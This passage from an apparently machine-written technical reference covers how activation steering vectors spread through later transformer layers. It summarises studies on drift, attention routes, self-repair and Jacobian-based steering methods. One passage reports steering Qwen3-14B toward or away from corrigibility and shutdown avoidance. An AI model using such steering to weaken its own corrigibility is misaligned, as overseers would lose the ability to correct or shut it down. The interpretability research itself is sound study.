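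But two edits with the same gain can have opposite effects. Hu and colleagues split the difference after the chosen layers, $\delta_b$, into a part along the original difference $\delta_a$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\delta_b=(1+q)\,\delta_a+r,\qquad \text{gain}^2=(1+q)^2+\rho^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert\delta_a\rVert}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the relative length of the new part, not a relative strength. Suppose the layers erase a fifth of the original difference, so $q=-0.2$, and add a perpendicular part with $\rho=0.6$. The gain is $\sqrt{0.64+0.36}=1$, the same as if the layers had left the difference unchanged. If the logit of the correct answer depends on that perpendicular direction, then $r$ raises the logit and $-r$ lowers it, but the gain is 1 in both cases.

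In Qwen3-32B, replacing the direction of $r$ while keeping $q$ and $\rho$ fixed could change the answer. In another test, Hu and colleagues shifted the output of one attention step along the difference between the original and the rewritten question. This corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, while shifts of the same size in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts.

The gain at a given injection layer therefore depends on the vector's direction, its strength and the prompt. Averaging over random directions hides the few that the model amplifies, and measuring only tiny edits misses the edge of the plateau. A layer's average sensitivity may still help choose where to steer, but it can't show how strong the vector needs to be.

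A plateau edge could also explain why the Llama 2 vector of Panickssery and colleagues lost its effect so suddenly around layer 17, where it was probably only about 30% weaker in relative terms than at layer 13. In the 30-layer calculation above, an edit that covers 55% of the line produces 95% of the full change, and one 30% weaker produces about 1%. With only 10 layers left, the same weakening lowers the effect from 63% to 24%, so the explanation works less well for a vector added halfway up the model. Measuring the effect at a range of strengths at both layers would show whether the explanation is right. If the vector had fallen back inside a plateau at layer 17, making it about 40% stronger would restore most of its effect, whereas extra strength would help much less if the model had already used the information by then.

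## What happens to a steering vector between the injection layer and the output?

Most perturbation experiments use edits with no intended effect, such as random directions or steps towards an unrelated prompt. Steering vectors are selected or trained to change behaviour, so later layers may process them differently. Some experiments measure how the change a steering vector makes to the residual stream shifts direction across later layers. Others remove the vector at a later layer, or block one of the paths that carry its effect, and check whether the steered behaviour persists.

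### The shift drifts with depth

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of extracting them from pairs of prompts. They added a vector, initially all zeros, to the output of one layer and updated only that vector, rewarding correct answers to math problems. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and vectors at very different depths raised accuracy by similar amounts.

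An early vector might work because the layers above turn it into the vector that training would have found higher up. To test this, they ran each model with and without a vector and recorded the difference in the residual stream at every later layer. They compared each token's shift with the average shift over all tokens, and also with the vector trained at that later layer. For the vector at layer 0 of Qwen, the cosine similarities were:

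| Layer of measurement | 1 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 27 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the average shift | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| With that layer's own vector | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

One layer after injection, the shift is still nearly the same for every token. In Qwen, its cosine with the average shift was then at least 0.8 for every injection layer. The cosine later fell to around 0.3 for vectors injected at the earliest layers and rose again near the output. Llama's shifts diverged across tokens faster, with cosines as low as 0.74 after one layer. For the vector injected at layer 0, the cosine reached its minimum of 0.24 at layer 11 of 32 and rose through most of the upper layers.

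The square of this cosine is roughly the share of a shift's squared length that lies along the common direction. At layer 25 of Qwen, the cosine is 0.31, so that share is about a tenth. The direct path is identical for every token, so the variation in the rest must come from the indirect path. But the shifts have kept a clear common direction, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

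By contrast, the shift's similarity to the later layers' own vectors falls to chance level. An early vector therefore doesn't turn into the later ones. Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues also trained replacement vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither replacement performed as well as the original, and the researchers concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

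Two vectors are limited evidence for that conclusion. At the top of Qwen, the average shifts produced by steering at any two layers below the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Some agreement at the output was expected because all the vectors were trained for the same reward, and it doesn't show whether their effects propagated through the layers in the same way.

### A bottleneck and a shortcut

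Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen worked much less well than those at neighbouring layers. To find out why, Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at several points between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector placed just after the normalisation at layer 25's input largely recovered the lost accuracy, so that normalisation was limiting the vectors at layers 23 and 24. Vectors from lower layers pass through the same normalisation but did well, presumably because the blocks in between convert part of their effect into a form that survives it. Theories based on average gains would not have predicted this bottleneck.

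A steering vector added at the last layer passes through no further blocks. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, it adds a fixed amount to the logits of certain tokens. This matters most for tokens that are already plausible. Raising a logit by 2 increases a probability of 10% to 45%, but a probability of 0.01% only to 0.07%.

In Qwen, the last-layer vector mostly promoted the word "To" at the start of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the benefit came from one word that influenced the rest of the answer as ordinary text. Llama's last-layer vector promoted "Step" in the same way, though more weakly. The final shift from Qwen's last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with those from other layers' vectors.

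### Taking the vector out again

Cosines don't show which part of the shift changes the output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the subtraction happens after block $m$, the difference that remains is

$$(\tilde h_m-h_m)-\alpha v=\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m}\big[F_k(\tilde h_{k-1})-F_k(h_{k-1})\big],$$

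which is the indirect path accumulated so far. The behaviour should survive if the blocks up to $m$ have already converted the vector into something else that later blocks can use.

The toy network from the start of this reference does that. Steering with $\alpha v=(2,0)$ before block 1 raises the stream after that block from $(2,3)$ to $(4,5)$, because block 1 copies the first slot into the second. Subtracting $(2,0)$ leaves $(2,5)$, which the remaining blocks turn into $(1,6)$. The probability of "yes" is then 0.99, up from 0.88 without steering.

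Trained models behaved differently. Shih and colleagues used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added each vector at the last token of a prompt whose demonstrations had shuffled answers. Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases (seven vectors in each of two models). Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

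The vector had to stay in the residual stream through most of the network to have an effect. Comparison vectors began to have an effect even when subtracted earlier, at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so a vector's survival alone doesn't prove that the model has formed a representation of the task.

However, subtracting the whole vector removes too much if a block has already erased part of it. In the toy network, subtracting after block 2 leaves the first slot at 0 instead of its unsteered value of 1. An early subtraction could therefore fail because the excess pushes the activations opposite to the steering vector, even if the model had already converted part of the vector.

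These results are compatible with the drift that Sinii and colleagues measured, because the indirect path can make up most of the shift's length while the behaviour still depends on the direct path. The studies also used very different vectors, one trained and added throughout the text, the other averaged from attention heads and added at a single token.

### Vectors far larger than natural changes

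Shih and colleagues also compared their vectors with the changes the models produce on their own. Each shuffled test prompt had a version with correct demonstrations, so they could copy the final token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one. Copying it at the injection block and every later block was the reference, with a score of 1.

| Edit to the final prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
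|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one block | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at the length chosen for steering | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another task's vector at the length chosen for steering | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction at the length chosen for steering | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, they had almost no effect. In Llama, only the right task's vector worked. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well, so part of the effect in Qwen could be produced by any large, structured vector.

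The choice of layer may explain much of this gap. The vectors came from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the best injection points were blocks 7 and 8. Those blocks come before the heads write the task information to the final token, so the natural change there is small. Copying the correct activation there also leaves the shuffled demonstrations in place, so later heads can still attend to them.

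Steering vectors also don't generally need to be so large. In contrastive activation addition, a multiplier of 1 adds the average difference in activations between contrasting examples, without scaling it. This was enough to shift Llama 2's answers in experiments by Panickssery and colleagues.

### An edit that the model calculates with

Some edits do more than push the output towards an answer. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token that reported this bit, they flipped it in the layer 12 activation by editing only 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, and the written token stayed the same.

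The model then computed the next state from the flipped bit in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits to the same number of dimensions did this in about 2% of cases. When the experimenters changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer. They call such an editable value a register.

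A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state in 64% of test cases, even though its cosine with the register edit was only 0.25 and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the register's dimensions. Quite different edits can therefore produce similar behaviour. Fine-tuning had specifically taught the model to write out its state, so it is unclear how many registers of this kind exist in ordinary models.

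Skip connections can carry an edit through the residual stream for ten layers before any component makes decisive use of it. Under the first set of rules, nearly all of the register's effect went through one attention connection in layer 22, and removing that connection cut the effect by 94%. Under the second set, the effect was spread more widely, and removing four connections in layers 19 to 25 cut it by 69%.

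### Which components carry the effect

An edit can change where attention looks, through queries and keys, or what it copies, through values. Suppose every token receives the same vector $v$, and a head gives token $j$ the weight $w_j$. With those weights held fixed and normalisation left out, the head's output before its final projection changes by

$$\sum_j w_j W_V v = W_V v,$$

because the weights add up to 1. ($W_V$ is the matrix that computes values.) The vector passes through the head in full, whichever tokens it attends to.

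*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha) measured how much this route matters when a vector controls whether a model refuses requests, by blocking one route at a time in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

| Blocked route | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Any change in attention weights | 9% |
| Any change in attention values | 64% |
| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47% |
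| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45% |

(The losses overlap, so they don't add up to a total.) Changes in attention patterns therefore mattered little. In each model, 8% to 11% of the connections above the injection layer were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

Cheng and colleagues also compared refusal vectors built by three methods in Gemma and Llama. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. This weakens the case for inferring different mechanisms from low cosines, as Sinii and colleagues did, although they compared vectors between layers and Cheng and colleagues compared them within a layer.

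Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal at one layer per model, so the role of each component may differ for other concepts and layers. The reasoning vector just below Qwen's last block mostly bypassed attention. A single head's value projection accounted for the rest of the effect, while changing the queries or keys of any one head did little. In Llama, no single head accounted for the rest of the effect.

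### How an edit reaches later tokens

Steering one token changes its keys and values in every block above the injection layer. The model caches these keys and values, and later tokens attend to them, so they continue to have an effect after the steering stops. The steered model may also generate a different token, which then enters the first layer as input and passes through the whole network.

When only one token carries the vector, attention dilutes it. A later token that gives the steered token 2% of its attention receives about a fiftieth of $W_Vv$. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out how much stronger the steering of a single token $j$ must be to replace steering at strength $\lambda$ on a whole set of tokens $S$:

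$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{w_j}.$$

If attention is spread evenly over 128 steered tokens, $\beta$ is 128 times $\lambda$. If token $j$ receives half of the attention to those tokens, $\beta$ is only twice $\lambda$. The formula is approximate because it ignores changes to the keys, but in OLMo 3 7B the strength it gave produced the smallest average error in attention output of all the strengths tested.

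A steered token can even stand in for an extra word in the prompt. Suppose attention gives an existing token the unnormalised weight $a_n$ and value $u_n$, and a new prompt word would have weight $a_p$ and value $u_p$. The head's output is the same if the existing token instead has

$$\text{weight } a_n+a_p \quad\text{and value}\quad \frac{a_nu_n+a_pu_p}{a_n+a_p}.$$

Zhu and Zhu prove that a single added vector can achieve both, as long as some direction changes the key's match with the query without changing the value. The result is exact for one head and one query, and the error grows at most linearly as the query moves away from those for which it holds. They don't claim it extends to a whole model.

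In their experiments, steering only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. This held even when the steering targeted the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning. They acknowledge that the effect could have persisted through the altered activations or through the generated text. Giving an unsteered model the opening words of a steered answer would help separate these explanations.

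### Later tokens stop reading

Steering a token can no longer affect later tokens through attention if they have already received the relevant information from it at earlier layers. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that, in a model that processes both images and text, steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers, and setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's text. This fits the suggestion by Panickssery and colleagues that Llama 2 had already used the relevant information by about layer 17.

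Text models show a similar change halfway through their layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed these outputs a lot, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect. When they skipped second-half layers only for earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, except for a few layers at the very top.

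Skipping layers in the second half of the model still affected the current next-word prediction about as much as skipping earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these later layers mostly refine the prediction at their own position, largely independently of one another. Their outputs are also smaller relative to the residual stream, except, again, in the last few layers.

For steering, this suggests that a vector added in the upper half of the layers mainly affects the next word at each steered position. It can also affect later words by changing the generated text, but much less through attention. Injecting at an early layer should therefore matter more when steering only a few prompt tokens than when steering every generated token. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by varying both the layer and the number of steered tokens.

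Csordás and colleagues also found that layer outputs tend to point against the existing residual stream in much of the first half of the network and reinforce it in the second half. This could be why the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B became more alike again in its upper layers. But it doesn't easily explain the results in Qwen, where the shifts kept diverging until close to the output.

### Components that counteract an edit

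Later layers can also cancel part of a change. Researchers first noticed this when they removed model components to study their function. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLPs that lowered the score of the most likely next word. Rushing and Nanda later tested individual attention heads on a broad sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), they report compensation in many later layers of several models, but describe it as imperfect and noisy.

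Removing a component's output is the same as adding its negative to the residual stream, so these experiments are a form of steering. They left open whether the compensating components activate only when an output is removed or counteract the signal all the time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, favour the second answer. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families while these judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict. They varied the signal $\lambda$ in those neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). For each later component, they measured its contribution $E$ to the correct verdict, which closely followed a straight line:

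$$E(\lambda)=E(0)+\gamma\lambda.$$

A component with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the verdict more when the signal is stronger. Weakening the signal also reduces this opposition, which looks as if a repair had been triggered. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These components were chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The cancellation was far from complete, since reversing the signal in the main neurons still removed more than half of the models' preference for the correct verdict.

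Beyond $\lambda=-1$, the counterweights' response levelled off. If the same happens with steering vectors, strong steering would overcome them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a vector moves a logit by 1 per unit of strength, and the counterweights cancel 0.6 per unit up to a strength of 1, then stay at a total of 0.6. The net effect is 0.4 at strength 1 and 1.4 at strength 2, so doubling the strength multiplies the effect by 3.5. A weak vector could then seem ineffective even without an activation plateau.

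A similar result comes from diffusion language models, which produce text by refining all of it over several steps. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a model's internal estimate of how far along it is in this process. After an edit at layer 6, classifiers that read the estimate from activations in the final blocks gave almost the same values as without steering. Only extreme edits left a lasting difference. The classifiers track only this estimate, so other effects of the edit may have survived.

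### Resistance in the generated text

A model can also recover after it has started to write the wrong thing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while steering every generated token towards an unrelated concept. In one case, the model answered a question about probability by writing about body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering continued.

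Such a restart led to a better answer in 3.8% of steered responses. In four smaller models the rate was below 1%, and none of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back to the topic without comment.

The restarts don't necessarily mean that the model detects an edit to its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the beginning of a steered answer with steering turned off, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. The model's own off-topic text was enough to make it correct itself, and steering made these corrections less frequent and less successful.

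Text also helped the model stay on topic afterwards. On a separate relevance score, steered continuations averaged 8.7 without help, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so on-topic text in general explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from activity inside the model that the correction sets off. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 learned features associated with self-correction, restarts became 25% less common, while switching off random features did not reduce successful corrections.

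## Can a linear model of the later layers predict and control the effect?

Later layers can pass a steering vector on, convert it into something else or cancel it. If they did this roughly linearly, one could predict the result of any edit with a single matrix, the Jacobian from the injection layer to a later layer. One could then directly compute the vectors with the greatest reach and plan edits at several layers together. Researchers have tried both. The Jacobian has worked well for finding candidate directions but has been much less reliable for predicting the effect of a strong edit.

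### The directions with the greatest linear reach

For a small edit $v$, the change at the later layer is $Jv$. The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as

$$J=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions at the injection layer, the left singular vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular directions at the later layer, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain from $v_i$ to $u_i$. Any edit of length one is a mixture $v=\sum_i c_iv_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2=1$, so

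$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2=\sum_i \sigma_i^2c_i^2\le\sigma_1^2.$$

The squared gain is thus a weighted average of the $\sigma_i^2$. It is largest when all the weight is on $v_1$, so the top right singular vector has the greatest linear reach.

Computing $J$ in full for a model with 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 backward passes. Power iteration finds the leading directions without it:

1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length one.
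2. Compute $Jv$, the change that $v$ causes at the later layer. Automatic differentiation, which normally supplies the gradients for training, can do this without building $J$.
3. Compute $J^\top(Jv)$ by backpropagation.
4. Rescale the result to length one and go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the part along $v_1$ soon dominates. The algorithm can find several singular vectors if it runs on several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after each round.

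The three-block toy network from the start of this reference has the following Jacobian from bottom to top, along its unsteered run:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from $(1,0)$, power iteration gives:

| Round | Direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 0.000) | 1.118 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 1.459 |
| 2 | (0.751, 0.660) | 1.460 |
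| 3 | (0.750, 0.662) | 1.460 |

The other singular vector, $(-0.662, 0.750)$, has a gain of only 0.342. Each round shrinks its share of the mixture by a factor of $(1.460/0.342)^2\approx18$, so two rounds are enough here. Convergence takes more rounds when the top singular values are close together.

### Power Steering

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand steer a model with singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers, a method they call Power Steering. Computing the top few vectors for one pair of layers takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes, so it is practical to scan every pair of layers in a model.

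They compared it with contrastive vectors and with MELBO, a nonlinear method from the post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO fixes the length of the added vector and trains its direction to make the actual change at a later layer as large as possible. This is the problem $v_1$ solves when the vector is very short, but with longer vectors the training can also exploit thresholds and other nonlinear effects.

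The comparison used Qwen3-14B and seven question sets about risky behaviour in advanced AI. Power Steering and MELBO, both based on the effect between layers, steered more strongly than contrastive vectors. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on the logits of the first answer token, but MELBO did modestly better when a second model judged sampled text.

An earlier test on the same model covered two of these behaviours, corrigibility and shutdown avoidance. Power Steering and MELBO each computed 12 vectors from a single prompt, adding them at layer 7 and measuring the change at layer 32. The contrastive vector was computed from 150 prompts and added at layer 22. With all three methods, the share of corrigible answers changed roughly in proportion to steering strength, but the model still gave the unintended answer to many individual prompts.

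The contrastive vector was weaker, but it never stopped the model from choosing an answer. The other vectors often did at high strength, usually in only one of the two directions. The test also favoured the layer-to-layer methods, because their best vector was chosen from 12 candidates by its effect on evaluation prompts, whereas the contrastive method had only one candidate.

The most striking result comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Asked for $a\times b$ after "a=5+6, b=2+7", this model usually copied the pattern of earlier answers and got about 6% of such problems right. A scan of all 378 pairs of layers found a vector that raised accuracy to 90% by making the model work through the steps. MELBO had earlier found a similar vector in Qwen-1.8B-Base, which raised accuracy from 11% to 63%. Further tests of the Power Steering vector, and of a second one added at layer 9, gave these accuracies, rounded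 to whole percentages:

| Problems | Vector at layer 7 | Vector at layer 9 | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format as the original prompt | 80% | 83% | 8% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 71% | 69% | 0% |
| Three variables instead of two | 85% | 90% | 6% |
| Several operations in a row | 84% | 90% | 11% |
| Word problems, easy | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Word problems, hard | 68% | 54% | 79% |

The model already got 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. They seem to have made it use this ability on a format where it otherwise guessed. The same vectors did harm on hard word problems, which the model already solved step by step. The steering strength was tuned for the short problems, so weaker steering might have done less damage.

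### Great reach in an unknown direction

The vector that led the model to solve the arithmetic problems ranked second for its pair of layers, and the top-ranked one did not help. In Qwen3-8B, too, lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the next-token probabilities the most. A large change in probabilities sometimes affected only the formatting.

One reason is that singular values measure the total change in the activation, including changes that matter little to the answer. The toy network's answer depends on the difference between its two logits, $y-x$. A unit edit along the top singular vector raises this difference by 1.04. A unit edit along $(0.447, 0.894)$ has a lower gain, 1.36, but raises the difference by 1.12. The second singular vector has less than a quarter of the top one's gain and still raises the difference by 0.42. Reversing an edit doesn't change its gain, so power iteration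 also can't determine which sign steers towards the wanted behaviour.

Superposition is another difficulty for a linear model, because its singular vectors can mix features that overlap. Suppose later layers respond equally strongly to two features with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the two responses are perpendicular to each other. The top singular vector is then $(0.894,0.447)$, which lies exactly halfway between the two features and activates both. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, a follow-up post to MELBO, models the effect of an edit as a sum of separate features, each with its own response function. If the responses are linear, the best fit is the singular value decomposition, which is sure to recover the features only if they are perpendicular. Quadratic and exponential responses can separate overlapping features. In the post's tests on new prompts, vectors from the exponential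 fit worked best and those from the linear fit worked least well.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that the most sensitive directions actively harm steering. They scored each steering vector by the probability of a target word at the start of the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and measured how sharply the resulting loss curves in each direction. The main part of this curvature is

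$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top C J\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the injection layer to the logits and $C$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The sharpest directions are therefore mostly those that later layers turn into large changes among plausible next words.

Azizi and colleagues then steered with only the part of a contrastive vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. This favoured the wrong word on more than half of the inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, and on every input in some of them. Subtracting that part from the full vector removed only about 1% to 5% of its squared length but improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions they tried.

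They attribute the failures to erratic amplification that varies between inputs. But an edit that is wrong on every input is consistent, and a small edit with the opposite sign might well be right on most of them. In three of the four tasks, the full contrastive vector also had the wrong sign at most layers, which may be why its sharp part did too. Their score also doesn't subtract the unsteered difference between the two words, so it may count inputs on which the model already favoured the wrong word as failures. The improvement from removing the sharp part is harder to explain in these ways. It suggests that a small component with great reach can make a vector worse even when its other components are useful, which is compatible with Power Steering finding good vectors by testing many candidates.

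### How edits at several layers add up

In a linear model, the effects of edits at different layers simply add:

$$\Delta h_L\approx\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,J_{\ell\to L}\,v_\ell.$$

If ten edits each change the final stream by a vector of length 1, the total change has length 10 when the vectors point the same way and about 3.2 when they are mutually perpendicular. The changes can also cancel, even if the edits are identical. In the toy network, adding $(1,0)$ before block 1 changes the final stream by $(0.5,1)$, which favours "yes". Adding it after block 1 changes the final stream by $(0.5,0)$, which favours "no" by the same amount. Together, the two edits leave the probability of "yes" unchanged at 0.88.

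Contrastive vectors also overlap across layers, because the difference measured at one layer usually includes much of the difference from the layer below. Suppose the difference has length 1 at each of ten layers, and each block passes it on unchanged. Adding the full difference at every layer then moves the activation by 10, when one addition would have been enough. One remedy is to compute the vectors in order, measuring each layer's difference only after applying the edits below it. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a mean-difference method produced fewer toxic continuations when its vectors were computed in order than when they were not, with the rate falling from 1.12% to 0.68% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% in Llama-3-8B. A related method that rescales activations as well as shifting them improved much less.

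Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, instead choose vectors that should reinforce one another. From neighbouring layers, they select learned features that are active on the same inputs and point in similar directions, then average the selected features at each layer. When they dropped or reversed the requirement for similar directions, the text became incoherent on the hardest behaviours. In their tests of ordinary contrastive vectors, steering at several layers beat steering at a single layer in four of the five cases where both had a setting that kept the text fluent.

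However, edits in similar directions can still cancel, as the two edits in the toy network did despite a cosine similarity of 1. Whether the effects add up depends on whether the lower edit, after passing through the blocks in between, has the same effect as the upper one. Skip connections often make cosine similarity a reasonable stand-in for this comparison, but it can be tested directly with a Jacobian.

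### Feedback from layer to layer

Engineers face a similar problem when a heater has to bring a room to a set temperature. A common solution is a PID controller, which bases its correction on the current error (P, for proportional), the sum of past errors (I, for integral) and the latest change in the error (D, for derivative). Nguyen and colleagues apply it across layers. With $r_k$ the mean difference between wanted and unwanted activations at layer $k$, they add

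$$u_k=K_p\,r_k+K_i\sum_{j<k}r_j+K_d\,(r_k-r_{k-1}).$$

The first term alone is ordinary contrastive steering. To analyse the rule, they linearise each block and show that the remaining mean difference $e_k$ follows

$$e_{k+1}=\bar A_k\,(e_k-u_k)+w_k,$$

where $\bar A_k$ is the block's average Jacobian and $w_k$ collects what the average leaves out, such as differences between prompts.

In a one-dimensional example with $\bar A=1$, a constant disturbance $w=0.2$ and a starting error of 1, using only $K_p=0.5$ reduces the error to 0.4, where each correction exactly offsets the new disturbance. Setting $K_i=0.1$ adds a correction that grows while the error is positive. The error then crosses zero after about five layers, reaches $-0.09$ at layer 8 and returns towards zero. The derivative term reduces this overshoot.

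In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the full rule lowered toxicity further than the ordered mean-difference method, to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. But they compute the vectors in advance from average activations, so the steering can't adjust to prompts that need more or less of it.

### Planning the edits with Jacobians

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses the Jacobians to plan edits ahead of time and measures each prompt's activations along the way. It adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool for guiding aircraft and robots, to find the set of edits that minimizes a combined penalty for missing the target and making large edits.

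Let $A_k$ be the Jacobian of block $k$, computed at the average activation for the wanted behaviour, and let $u_k$ be the edit added after that block. The matrices $Q_k$ and $R_k$ set the costs of squared deviations from the target and squared edits. Starting at the last layer with $S=Q$, the Riccati recursion works backwards:

$$K_k=(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}A_k,$$

$$S_k=Q_k+A_k^\top\big[S_{k+1}-S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\big]A_k.$$

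$S_k$ gives the cost of a deviation at layer $k$ if all later edits are optimal, and the feedback gain $K_k$ converts the deviation into an edit.

A two-block example with a single-number activation shows how this accounts for what later layers do. Suppose the activation starts one unit short of its target, block 1 passes the shortfall on unchanged, and the objective penalizes only the final error and the squared edits, with equal weight.

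| Gain of block 2 | Edit after block 1 | Edit after block 2 | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Most of the correction should come before block 2 if that block amplifies edits, since a small edit there has a larger effect downstream, and after block 2 if it absorbs them. In this simple case, the first edit divided by the second equals the gain of block 2.

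For steering, Skifstad and colleagues track only how strongly the activation $h_k$ expresses the wanted concept. With $v_k$ the contrastive direction of length one and $\beta_k^*$ the target, they add

$$u_k=\big(\beta_k^*-v_k\cdot h_k\big)\,K_kv_k$$

to the last token at every layer. The edit gets smaller as the activation approaches the target. The target is a multiple $\lambda$ of the length of the contrastive difference at that layer, which adapts it to the growth of activations with depth.

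Recomputing the Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow, so the method uses one fixed set of gains. This makes sense only if a block's Jacobian is similar across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians per layer and compared their leading output directions on a scale from 0 to 1. Jacobians from unrelated prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers and less in the middle, where even those from prompts on the same topic scored only around 0.5. Because the score ignores input directions, two Jacobians that respond to perpendicular inputs but write to the same outputs would score 1, even though they predict different results for the same edit.

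Their test of linearisation error is more direct. If $\delta_k$ is the deviation from a reference path at layer $k$, they prove that

$$\lVert\delta_k\rVert\le\lVert\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\lVert\delta_1\rVert+\sum_{i<k}\lVert\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert+\frac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

$\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the corrected Jacobians $A_i-K_i$ from layer $j$ up to layer $k-1$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ appears because the reference path is an average that the model wouldn't follow exactly, and $L_i$ measures the curvature of block $i$. The last term is the linearisation error, which quadruples when the deviation doubles. If the corrected Jacobians shrink deviations enough, early errors fade instead of accumulating.

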